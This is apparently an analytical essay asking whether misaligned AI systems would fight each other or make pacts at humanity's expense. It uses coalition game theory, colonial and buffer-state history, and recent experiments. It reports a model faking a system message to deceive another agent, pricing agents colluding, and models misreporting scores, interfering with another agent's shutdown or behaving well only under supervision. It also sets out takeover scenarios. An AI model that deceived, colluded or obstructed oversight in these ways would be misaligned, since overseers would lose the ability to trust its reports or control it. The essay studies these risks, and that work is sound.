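Others expect more variety. Developers may use much the same algorithms but fine-tune their models (train them further) on different data for different tasks, which could change what the models want as well as what they do. The opposing view is that fine-tuning a very capable model mostly determines which task it performs and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. Which view is right may depend on whether advanced models already have stable goals before fine-tuning.

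Identical copies can also be rivals. If two copies both want as many paperclips as possible to exist, neither minds which of them makes the paperclips. But if each wants the highest possible number on its own counter, and both counters need electricity, they compete for the same power stations. People are built much alike and still go to war, partly because each cares especially about their own life and family. Copies with such goals might still reach a deal more easily than people do, because each could predict the other so well.

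If AI systems have similar goals and reason in similar ways, people are less likely to be caught in a war between them, and there is less need for work to prevent one. But people also lose the benefits of rivalry. The systems might all behave well until they could act together, so no early attempt by a single system would warn people of the danger. People would also be less likely to find a partly aligned ally among them.

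Developers could make their systems more varied. This would make a pact among the systems harder and give people more chances to find an ally or an informer. But it would also increase the number of conflicting goals, which could make a war between the systems more likely.

### Would law among AI systems protect people?

People with very different goals usually live together without fighting, because courts and police settle their disputes. AI systems could do the same while remaining misaligned with one another and with us. On this view, wars result mainly from the failure of the institutions that keep the peace. If those institutions failed, each side might include both humans and AI systems, so the fighting wouldn't necessarily be between AI systems and humanity.

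According to *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks having laws is more important than having shared values. His reasoning resembles that of someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has no work to sell, so they want cheap goods and safety from robbery, and they don't need to care much what their new neighbours value. If AI systems kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live off their own property even when machines did everything better.

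Outsiders can also check compliance with rules more easily than they can check values. *How do you tell* gives the example of a company's toilet breaks. It is hard to find out whether employees got the breaks they were due, but almost impossible to tell whether the company's decisions about breaks best served everyone's values. The same would be true of a powerful AI system, whose values most people would have no way to inspect.

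In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings today and secure property rights in future could ensure that many of one's descendants survive, even alongside much richer neighbours. He bases this partly on interest rates, which have long been high, and on wages, which are typically far above what people need to live.

Wages would give people little protection once machines could do their work more cheaply, and savings might not be enough either. Hanson concedes that rich neighbours could outbid people's descendants for scarce goods such as land with a sea view. Electricity and farmland might become scarce in the same way. Suppose people have an income of 10 units a year and spend 5 on food and power. If demand from AI systems triples the price of both, they will cost 15 units, and people could starve without anyone breaking the law. People would be safer if they owned the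 farms and power plants.

A greater danger is that the systems might change the law. Laws that kept the peace among slave owners didn't protect enslaved people. Whether an AI legal order would include people depends on why its members obey it. *How do you tell* points out that organisations follow rules because of incentives, not natural inclination. It concludes that rules matter more than values if humanity still has a say, but that values may matter most if the first AI system is so powerful that only its programmer has any influence.

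People might keep their legal protection if removing it would frighten some of the AI systems. Suppose systems A and B take human property on the grounds that people are too weak to defend it. System C, the next weakest, may conclude that its own property is no longer safe and oppose the seizure. This would be especially likely if C expected newer models to overtake it soon.

But the line between humans and machines is easy to see, so it could serve as a focal point, like the coastlines and weapon types that states treat as limits in their wars. If every system expected the others to stop at that line, C could help to take human property without fearing for its own. The argument from fear is stronger if the systems differ a lot in strength, or if some already ignore the line by owning property jointly with people.

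### Who would be excluded next?

This fear has a counterpart in research on dictatorships and ruling groups. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies which coalitions are self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup can throw out the rest and remain stable itself. It finds that under simple majority rule, coalitions of three or more can be self-enforcing, but coalitions of two almost never are.

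The reason is easiest to see if any group with a majority of the strength can expel everyone else. Suppose system A has 45 units of strength, system B has 35 and people have 20. A and B could expel people, but A would then be stronger than B and could expel it too, so B refuses. People should likewise refuse to join either system against the other, because that system could expel them afterwards. All three therefore stay together. People are safe in this example even though both systems are stronger than they are and neither cares about them.

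A group of three is stable in this way whenever its strongest member is weaker than the other two combined. So people's strength must exceed the difference between A's and B's. If A has 55 units, B has 35 and people have 10, A alone can expel the other two.

A fourth party changes the result, because three systems can form a stable group without people. The table gives two examples under the assumption that members of a coalition divide what they win in proportion to their strength, so each prefers the weakest stable coalition that can defeat everyone outside it.

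| Strength of each party | Coalition that forms | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| A 45, B 35, people 20 | A, B and people | Nobody |
| A 55, B 35, people 10 | A alone | B and people |
| A 32, B 27, C 22, people 19 | B, C and people | A |
| A 38, B 33, C 28, people 1 | A, B and C | People |

In the third row, B would get 27/81, or 33%, in a coalition with A and C, but 27/68, or 40%, in one with C and people. C also does better with people than with A. People are attractive partners because they are strong enough to help but weak enough to claim only a small share. The resulting coalition excludes A, the strongest system. This fits a more general result in the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, which identifies conditions under which the most powerful individuals don't belong to the ruling coalition.

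In the last row, people have almost nothing. B, C and people together would still be stronger than A, but B could then expel the other two, so C has no reason to join. The three systems form a stable group instead. Weakness therefore helps people only if they still have more than 5 units, the gap between B and C, because otherwise they are not useful to C.

These examples assume that the slightest advantage is decisive. If A and B have exactly 40 units each and people have 20, A and B can safely expel people because neither can then expel the other. Exact ties are rare, but in a real conflict a system with 41 units might not risk attacking one with 40. Two closely matched systems could therefore have a stable pact that excludes people, even though the simple model rules it out.

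Evidence from human politics suggests that a peace between AI systems could either include or exclude humans. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, so members of a ruling group have good reason to fear one another. But they also describe research showing that power in many such regimes is shared, often between factions that can't defeat each other, and that members of a wider oligarchy may prefer keeping their privileges to challenging the system. AI systems in such a balance might leave people's existing rights alone because reopening the settlement would endanger the systems' own rights. They might equally protect a settlement that had excluded people from the start.

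Egorov and Sonin also mention models in which rulers might extend the vote because they can't credibly promise better policies. Rulers can easily withdraw a promise, but a share of power gives people some means of defending themselves. People bargaining with AI systems have the same reason to prefer control of key assets to promises.

However, a system's fear of being excluded next protects people only while the systems can't make binding commitments to each other. In the first example, B refuses to join A against people because A could later turn on B. If the two could merge into a joint successor, B would have a guaranteed share and no further reason to keep people in the coalition.

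## How weaker peoples and states fared between rival powers

Both sides of the debate about pacts between AI systems appeal to colonial history. One contributor notes that the European empires constantly fought each other but still "more or less peacefully" divided up Africa and other continents. He or she expects AI systems to divide up the human world in the same way. Another replies that there was "very little inter-colonizer cooperation", and that local peoples did better or worse depending on which coloniser they sided with.

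Those who expect misaligned AIs to make a pact also use a story to illustrate the argument based on faster talks. In it, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two rival industrial nations off against each other, but the nations see through her scheme and settle at the tribe's expense.

The record partly supports both sides. Britain and France fought over North America and India in the 18th century, but divided much of Africa in the 19th without going to war with each other. The choice of ally also mattered, though often not for long. The Narragansett helped English colonists destroy the Pequot in 1637, but English colonists attacked the Narragansett in 1675. The second contributor cites the Cherokee as a people who did comparatively well, but the United States drove most of them west in the 1830s, when they had no European ally left.

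### The Haudenosaunee between France and Britain

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations, later six, in what is now upstate New York. They lived between French Canada and the English colonies, near the routes to the Great Lakes fur trade.

The rivalry between England and France at first hurt the Haudenosaunee badly. In the 1690s they fought France as allies of the English, and French expeditions destroyed several of their towns. England made peace with France in 1697, but the Haudenosaunee remained at war until 1701, when they made their own peace with France and its Native allies. They promised to stay neutral in future wars between the two empires and kept their ties with the English.

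Most of the Haudenosaunee stayed neutral for much of the next half-century, and both empires gave them guns, powder and cloth to keep them from joining the other side. They could choose between French and British traders, and each empire had a reason not to provoke them by seizing their land. Their position was much like that of humans whose help two AI systems are bidding for, and it doesn't fit the story of the outwitted tribe. Haudenosaunee diplomats understood the rivalry well and profited from it for decades, even though the British and French governments could negotiate directly at any time.

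The Haudenosaunee's position weakened when Britain defeated France. Many of them had joined the British in the Seven Years' War. In the 1763 peace treaty, France gave up its claims to Canada and the land east of the Mississippi, apart from New Orleans. No Native nation took part in the treaty. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back gifts and ammunition to Native nations because he no longer had to compete with the French for their support.

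The Haudenosaunee still had some leverage because they and their neighbours could make British rule expensive. Many Seneca, who belonged to the confederacy, joined the 1763 uprising against British forts. Britain then restored some of the gifts and forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, but settlers ignored the ban.

The American Revolution gave the Haudenosaunee two rival powers to deal with again. It also split the confederacy, and in 1779 an American army burned dozens of its towns. Most of the confederacy had fought on the British side, but when Britain made peace in 1783, it handed their land to the United States in a treaty that didn't mention them. This treaty gives stronger support than the 1763 treaty to the fear that rival powers will make a pact that excludes weaker peoples, since France left in 1763 because it had lost.

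### Poland in 1772

In the 1760s, Russia dominated Poland without annexing it, and preferred a weak but undivided Poland to sharing the country with Prussia and Austria. This preference gave Poland some protection from those two powers, but little from Russia, whose troops fought Polish rebels from 1768.

That year, Russia also went to war with the Ottoman Empire. It soon occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, in modern Romania and Moldova, and Austria threatened to intervene. Frederick II of Prussia was Russia's ally and didn't want to be dragged into a war with Austria. He also wanted the Polish land that separated East Prussia from the rest of his kingdom. Russia eventually agreed to give up its designs on Moldavia and Wallachia, and in August 1772 the three powers agreed to divide almost a third of Poland among themselves instead. The Polish parliament approved the loss the following year,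 with foreign troops in the capital.

The partition was in effect an exclusive pact, and it did help to avert a war between Austria and Russia by giving both something to gain from peace. But it is unclear how close they were to war, because Austria was short of money and its threat was at least partly a bluff. Frederick had wanted the land long before the crisis, so preventing war was also a convenient justification. The deal did not end the rivalry between Austria and Prussia, which went to war over Bavaria in 1778.

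Poland got another chance in 1788, when Russia was again at war with the Ottomans. It threw off Russian control, made an alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a new constitution in 1791. But Russia made peace with the Ottomans in 1792 and then invaded Poland. Prussia refused to help Poland and took a share of its land in a second partition in 1793. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest in 1795. Russia's war with the Ottomans had given Poland about four years, too little time to build an army that could defend it.

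### The division of Africa

In *Buffer zones*, Menon and Snyder (2017) liken the logic of the scramble for Africa to that of Poland's partition. They say the scramble followed the decline of British naval dominance, on which Britain's indirect rule in Africa had depended. In both places, a power that had been content with informal influence settled for a share of the land when it could no longer keep its rivals out.

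Fourteen governments met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885. No African ruler took part. The conference set rules for trade and shipping on the Congo and Niger rivers and for new claims on the coast. The powers agreed most of Africa's borders in separate treaties over the following years, not at the conference as is commonly believed. The conference's rules made it easier for them to reach these later deals without a war.

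These deals kept the peace between Europeans, but Africans still faced wars of conquest. Around the time of the conference, the powers also recognised King Leopold II of Belgium's claim to the Congo. His agents forced people there to collect ivory and rubber, and by many estimates violence, hunger and disease killed millions of them.

Rivalry between the powers helped some African rulers. Menelik II of Ethiopia obtained weapons from Italy, France and Russia, defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and kept his country independent. Samori Touré, who ruled an empire in West Africa, was less successful. He bought guns through British Sierra Leone and sought British protection against France, but Britain didn't want to quarrel with France over him. The French captured him in 1898. In an 1890 agreement in Brussels, the powers restricted the sale of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa,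 although smugglers and traders often got around the restrictions. This resembles an agreement between AI systems not to bid for human support.

War between the colonial powers would probably not have been better for Africans. Britain and France came close to war in 1898, when their forces met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, but France withdrew. The First World War gives some idea of what such a war might have been like. In East Africa, the British and German armies forced huge numbers of Africans to carry their supplies. Around 100,000 porters in British service died, mostly of disease, and the armies took so much food that many civilians starved. Africans also suffered when the empires agreed, and it is hard to say which did more harm without knowing how long a war would have lasted and who would have won.

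### Siam between British and French territory

Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent throughout this period. By the 1890s, Britain held Burma to Siam's west and much of Malaya to its south, while France was expanding from Vietnam and Cambodia in the east. King Chulalongkorn traded with several powers and hired advisers from smaller countries such as Belgium and Denmark while he built a central administration and a modern army.

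But the rivalry didn't protect all of Chulalongkorn's territory. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. He hoped for British help, but Britain advised him to give in. Siam surrendered its claims to the land east of the Mekong, which makes up most of modern Laos.

In 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya, the river on which Bangkok stands. Siam had no part in the negotiations, but the agreement protected the centre of the country, though not its outer regions. Siam gave up provinces in western Cambodia to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909, partly in return for legal concessions.

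Both empires benefited from having an independent country between their colonies, and either would have risked war with the other by conquering it. *The Role and Implications of Buffer States in Great Power Relations*, a student review by Færgeman, Friga and colleagues (2017), cites Menon and Snyder's general explanation that buffer zones arise when the strong powers on either side expect to lose more than they would gain from conquest. The promise of 1896 came close to an inclusive settlement for central Siam, though neither empire made it for Siam's sake.

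### How often buffer states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argued in *State Death in the International System* (2004) that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, are especially likely to lose their independence. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

Suppose each of two powers gets 50 units while the country between them is independent. If one power seizes it, that power gets 60 and the other gets 30. If both try, the fighting leaves each with 40. Each does better by trying to seize the country, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither tried. Binding promises to leave the country alone would keep it independent. But if the two powers could divide it peacefully and get 55 each, they would use binding promises to partition it. So the ability to commit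 protects a weaker party only if the stronger ones prefer leaving it intact to dividing it.

Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues (2022) analysed a more detailed game in which a passive buffer state lies between two aggressive states. Depending on the conditions, the game can end in peace with the buffer intact, peace after the buffer is eliminated, or a war that leaves one survivor. These outcomes closely match, respectively, an inclusive settlement, an exclusive pact and a decisive war between AI systems.

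To test her argument, Fazal compared how long buffer and non-buffer states survived. She counted a state as a buffer if it lay between two rival states, unless an ocean separated them, and as dead if it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of unsigned study notes on her article, gives the figures. Of the 202 states in the data, which begin in 1816, 50 died, 35 of them violently. At any given time, buffers were about 2.4 times as likely as other states to die violently, and about 3.1 times as likely to die by any means.

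If other states had a 0.5% chance of violent death each year, for example, buffer states would have a 1.2% chance. Over 50 years, the chance would be about 22% for other states and 45% for buffer states. Fazal also found a weak link between a state's power and its survival. In her later book, *State Death*, she allowed for rare exceptions in which something limited the neighbours' resources or their incentives to conquer.

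Other researchers have disputed the cause. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. If rivals often dispute the land between them, those disputes might explain why buffers die. But *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tested this explanation and found no support for it, and strong support for the buffer hypothesis. It also found that buffers are more likely to lose wars, which contributes to their deaths.

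That study included territorial contenders as well as recognised states. Lemke uses this term in *How States Die* for political organisations that control a populated territory without diplomatic recognition. Including them matters for the colonial comparison because Fazal's data cover only recognised states and so leave out most of the African societies that Europeans conquered. The data also begin too late to cover the partitions of Poland or the Haudenosaunee's dealings with France.

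Fazal's figures are strong evidence against the idea that rivalry between stronger powers generally protects the weak. But they don't show that one dominant power would be better, because the non-buffer states include strong and remote countries, whereas humans would be weak and close to the danger whether there were two misaligned AI systems or one. A better test would compare weak states that lie between two hostile powers with equally weak states next to a single hostile power.

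*Small States in Great Power Politics* (Efremova, 2019) is more optimistic about buffer states. It argues that a buffer can be a pivot in the rivalry, able to side with one power, seek help from a third or stay neutral. For this to work, the rival powers must be roughly equal, and the buffer must be strong enough to withstand some pressure, because a state that is too weak invites attack. These conditions fit Siam better than Poland.

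Fazal also found that violent state death almost ceased after 1945, which she attributed in the book to changing norms of conquest. If she is right, norms among strong states can protect weak ones even while the strong states remain rivals. But in the E-International Relations interview *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), she said she didn't expect the norm against conquest to last forever, and described Russia's seizure of Crimea as chipping away at it.

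### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These cases give some support to the claim that AI systems could make peace at human expense. The partitioning powers didn't need to like or trust each other much, and allies such as Prussia broke their promises when a better deal was available. But the cases also support the claim that people could gain from a rivalry, at least for a time, as the Haudenosaunee did for about 50 years.

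Historical cases may make human survival look more likely than it is, because empires usually needed the people they ruled. France needed Native hunters, traders and warriors. The powers that divided Poland wanted taxpayers and recruits, and colonial governments in Africa depended on African workers and soldiers. Most of a state's people could therefore survive its destruction, which is how Poland was able to regain its independence in 1918. AI systems that could replace human labour would have less reason to keep people alive. The closest precedents are cases such as Australia, where settlers mainly wanted the land and the Indigenous inhabitants often fared terribly.

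Some people within the empires also cared about colonised peoples. British and American campaigners publicised the atrocities in the Congo, and Belgium took the territory over from Leopold in 1908 under international pressure. Misaligned AI systems might have no such concern for humans, though a partly aligned system could play a role similar to the campaigners'.

Communication was also much slower in the 1750s. A letter took weeks to cross the Atlantic, and colonial forces began fighting in the Ohio valley in 1754 before their governments could react. By the time of the Berlin conference, the telegraph connected the European capitals. Faster contact may have made it easier for the European powers to divide Africa without fighting each other, which would support the argument that AI systems could exclude people by talking faster. But the same powers had even better communications in 1914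 and still went to war.

Frederick II could not verify what Russia or Austria intended, so he had to rely on alliances, armies and a rough balance in what each power took. AI systems that could check each other's plans might avoid the race Fazal describes, in which rivals each try to seize a buffer state before the other does. But this ability, like binding promises, would help humans only if both systems preferred to leave them alone, as Britain and France did with central Siam.

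Humans would have one advantage that none of these peoples had, because they will build the first powerful AI systems and choose how to train them and where to run them. The Haudenosaunee couldn't examine the British Empire before it reached them, change its aims or switch it off. The human advantage is greatest before the systems can resist, but that is also when people know least about which systems will become rivals.

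## What tests and incidents with current AI systems show

People ran the empires that divided Africa, and AI systems in their place might behave differently. Researchers can test this to some extent by having today's language models play rival states, sell the same goods or judge whether another AI system should stay in use. These tests provide some evidence about whether AI agents fall into conflicts that leave them all worse off, cooperate at people's expense, or side with one another against people.

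### Do AI agents fall into costly conflict?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they would do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and the 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

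In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, the crisis escalated to threats of an all-out nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into it. Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

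GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under time pressure. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every time it faced another model. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. This fits the theory that a party fights when it expects its position to get worse. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found model reasoning that favored acting before the balance shifted. But the instructions for at least some of the models included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so those models didn't have to infer this.

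The games also give a little evidence about commitment. When Claude played itself, both sides' announcements were highly credible, yet the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, its announcements were also highly credible, and the game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. With one game of each kind, it is hard to separate the effect of credibility from differences between the models.

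The simulation's design probably made conflict more likely. Every game ended with one winner, so two leaders who reached a fair compromise couldn't both succeed. Payne's instructions also gave the leaders personalities, making one side's leader unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The results show that current models can escalate very far when asked to lead a state in a crisis, but are weaker evidence that AI systems would choose war over a deal that better served both sides' goals.

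Models also tended to escalate in earlier war games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all of which tended to escalate at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took them occasionally. Payne cites another 2024 comparison, in which models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models often show a strong tendency to escalate in war games, but they vary substantially.

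Models also cooperate poorly over smaller stakes unless something makes cooperation worthwhile. Tewolde's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes CoopEval, a 2026 experiment in which six language models made more than 50,000 decisions in five games. Most of the games were social dilemmas, in which each player does best by acting selfishly but all would do better if everyone cooperated. When nothing in the game encouraged cooperation, the models averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

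Stronger reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make AI systems avoid conflict. Tewolde cites a 2025 finding by Li and Shirado that models built for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in the same year that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public goods games, where players decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. However, under standard game theory, acting selfishly is the rational choice in a one-off dilemma when nobody can make binding promises, so low cooperation may reflect sound reasoning rather than hostility.

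Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, set up a small competition for computing power. One agent had queued enough jobs to fill a shared server until its deadline. A second agent then arrived and could get nothing done unless the first gave up some of its server time. Of the five models in the study (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), Grok was the most willing to give way, but the gap between the most and least willing was only 17 percentage points. When the first agent refused, the second occasionally tried to trick it. For example, a Gemini agent sent a fake system message claiming that the task was over and that the other agent had to cancel its jobs. The targeted agents generally saw through these tricks.

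### Do they cooperate at other people's expense?

Price-fixing is a small-scale exclusive pact, with customers as the outsiders. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues, who claim to be the first to test whether language models that set prices would collude without being told to. The models kept prices above the competitive level, even when Fish and colleagues reworded the instructions.

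Those experiments mostly used identical or very similar agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined what happens when the sellers differ. In their theoretical model, two sellers charge a high price until one undercuts the other, and then both charge the competitive price permanently. Suppose each earns 15 units a month at the high price and 10 at the competitive price, while a seller that undercuts its rival earns 22 for one month. Let *δ* be how much a seller values next month's profit compared with this month's. Keeping the price high is worth 15/(1 − *δ*), and undercutting is worth 22 + 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). The high price is at least as good if

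*δ* ≥ (22 − 15)/(22 − 10) ≈ 0.58.

A seller that values next month's profit at 90% of this month's will therefore keep the price high, but one that values it at 50% will undercut its rival. One impatient seller is enough to break up the arrangement. A seller that can't see the market clearly can also break it up, because it may not notice when its rival undercuts it and so can't credibly threaten to punish undercutting.

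Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The agents set prices repeatedly without knowing how demand worked, and their instructions specified how far ahead to look when maximising profit. The experiments took more than 2,000 hours of computing.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
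| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data and one with less | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a simpler trial-and-error program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

This gives some support to the idea that developers could prevent pacts by making AI systems more varied, but it matters how they vary. A difference in size barely reduced prices, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Differences in patience, information and type of program reduced prices much more. Adding sellers also reduced prices, but only from the fourth onwards, since three agents raised prices more than two did.

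The experiments are less reassuring about misaligned systems with long-term goals, because these might all be patient. But in a further test with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected the agents' behavior.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which all sellers offer the same product and the cheapest gets every customer. This competition usually drives simpler learning programs to charge little more than their costs. After ten million rounds, this had happened in 25 of the 28 pairings the researchers tested, with ten runs of each.

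Some language models kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set a price every round and could see the full history of their rival's prices. When they saw only a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plans periodically, prices fell towards the competitive level. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both could still charge more than their costs. Whether models collude therefore depends on how companies deploy them as well as on which models they use.

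Sellers can also divide up a market instead of fixing its prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models acting as firms did this without communicating, by specialising in different products. It also cites work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The customers lost out although nobody had made an agreement. People who rely on AI systems to bargain for them might be vulnerable in the same way.

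The markets in these pricing experiments all repeat, so an agent that breaks an arrangement can expect its rivals to respond. The experiments therefore make everyday collusion between AI systems quite plausible, but they are much weaker evidence about a joint takeover, in which a system that betrays the others might escape punishment.

A test that Tewolde describes also gives some evidence on whether models would cooperate because they reason alike. Researchers gave models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or was arbitrary. The models also tended to overestimate their similarity to others. A system that makes this mistake could keep quiet about a plot while its partner reports it, so perceived similarity is currently a poor basis for a pact.

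### What happens when agents can make binding deals

The pricing agents had no way to enforce an agreement. CoopEval compared four mechanisms for encouraging cooperation in the same games to test what difference they make. The first is repetition, where the same agents meet again and can reward or punish one another's earlier behaviour. The second is reputation, where agents meet new partners who can see how they behaved before. The third is mediation, where agents can let a third party decide for them, and it acts according to who else has done so. The fourth is contracts, where agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

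| What the agents could use | Average cooperation score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.072 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, showing only the partner's own record | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

A simple example shows why contracts work so well. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both act selfishly. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5, so each agent does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does. Now suppose they agree that anyone who acts selfishly must give the other 3 points. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If its partner cooperates, it gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 for acting selfishly. If its partner acts selfishly, it gets 3 points for cooperating and only 1 for acting selfishly,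 because the two transfers cancel out.

Two sellers could use the same contract to fix prices, with a fine for whoever undercuts the other. CoopEval didn't measure this kind of harm, and Tewolde says work is still under way on whether such tools also help agents collude against third parties.

The mathematics has the same gap. Tewolde and colleagues proved that any of the four tools can in principle sustain an outcome that every player prefers to one where the game could otherwise settle, but this covers only the players. In the earlier example, two systems expect 30 units each from a war for everything and 50 each from a pact that leaves people with nothing. The proof applies to the pact if the systems are the only players. If people are players too, it applies instead to the settlement that gives the systems 31 units each and people 38, because all three prefer that to the war. It then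 doesn't apply to the pact, which is no better for people than the war, but it doesn't rule the pact out.

The effect of letting AI agents make binding deals depends on who takes part in the deals and who enforces them. In CoopEval, the experiment enforced the contracts. People who run a marketplace for AI agents could likewise enforce agreements to deliver goods or share a server, and refuse to enforce agreements to fix prices. They would lose this control if the agents could enforce deals themselves, for example by jointly building a successor AI to carry them out. Giving agents contracts that depend on human institutions would be safer than giving them ways to enforce deals on their own.

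In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues also estimated how the average score would change if the more successful models became more common over time. It fell to 0.021 without any of the tools and rose to 0.999 with contracts. Mediation and repetition did about as well as contracts. If companies copy whichever agents earn most, having contracts available could make cooperative agents much more common, whether or not their cooperation benefits outsiders.

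Reputation did surprisingly badly in CoopEval. Agents expressed more uncertainty about other players' intentions when they had to judge those players by their records, and giving agents more history made the results worse. This is a mild warning for people who hope to make deals with AI systems by building a record of keeping promises. An enforceable contract might persuade a system more easily. But CoopEval tested only two versions of reputation, and Tewolde thinks agents might have used it better if they could first agree on how to interpret a record.

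### Do they side with other AI systems against people?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect another AI agent when this conflicted with their instructions. In one scenario, a model had to score another agent's work, and an honest score would lead to that agent's shutdown. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other agent, for example by misreporting results or interfering with the shutdown. They protected even uncooperative agents, but protected cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99%. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention protecting peers (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

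Other researchers repeated part of the study with five models and 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and past relationship. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that models again protected other agents, and generally did so more when the model and the agent had worked well together. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

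In the replication, researchers also tested whether the models favoured AI systems over humans, by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tested showed no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI agent. The behaviour therefore looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than AI systems taking sides against humanity. It is still a problem for human control, because the models disobeyed their instructions in both cases, and a model that won't report a human colleague's failures may not report an AI system's plot either.

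It is unclear whether the problem will grow as models improve. Among five models of the Qwen3.5 family, larger ones generally protected their peers less. More reasoning made peer protection more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in GPT-5.2. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model, later stages of training hardly changed the total rate of misbehaviour, but they made the model less likely to try to copy the other agent to safety and more likely to behave well only under supervision.

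Models may also treat some AI systems better than others. Cassel and colleagues measured signs of concern for other agents in seven settings, such as comforting an agent in difficulty or sharing resources with it. Claude and Gemini showed more concern for agents of their own model family than for others, while Grok showed less. On average, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by up to 13 percentage points. If this carries over to more powerful systems, copies of one model might form a pact more easily than models from rival developers. But Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has linked such concern to collusion in current models.

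Cassel and colleagues also asked models to design experiments that might be unpleasant for other AI systems. Some models objected, refused or added safeguards, but the researchers saw no covert sabotage. So concern for other AI systems doesn't always lead models to deceive people.

A model can favour other AI systems without distrusting people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that the model it examined favoured the consensus of other AI systems most strongly, but didn't discount a human consensus.

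AI models seem to trust requests for power less when they come from AI agents than when they come from people. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) collected 495,936 responses from 24 models, mostly to requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. When a person asked for help taking power from someone else, the models refused 23.6% of the time. Rewriting these requests to come from an AI agent roughly doubled the odds of refusal. The same change raised the odds by a factor of only 1.43 for requests unrelated to power, so general wariness of AI agents explains only part of the difference.

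If current models generally favoured AI systems over people, one would expect the opposite result. However, the agents openly said they were AI systems, and the models had nothing to gain from helping them. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning. A model that refuses to advise an unknown agent might still join one that offers it something that would advance its goals.

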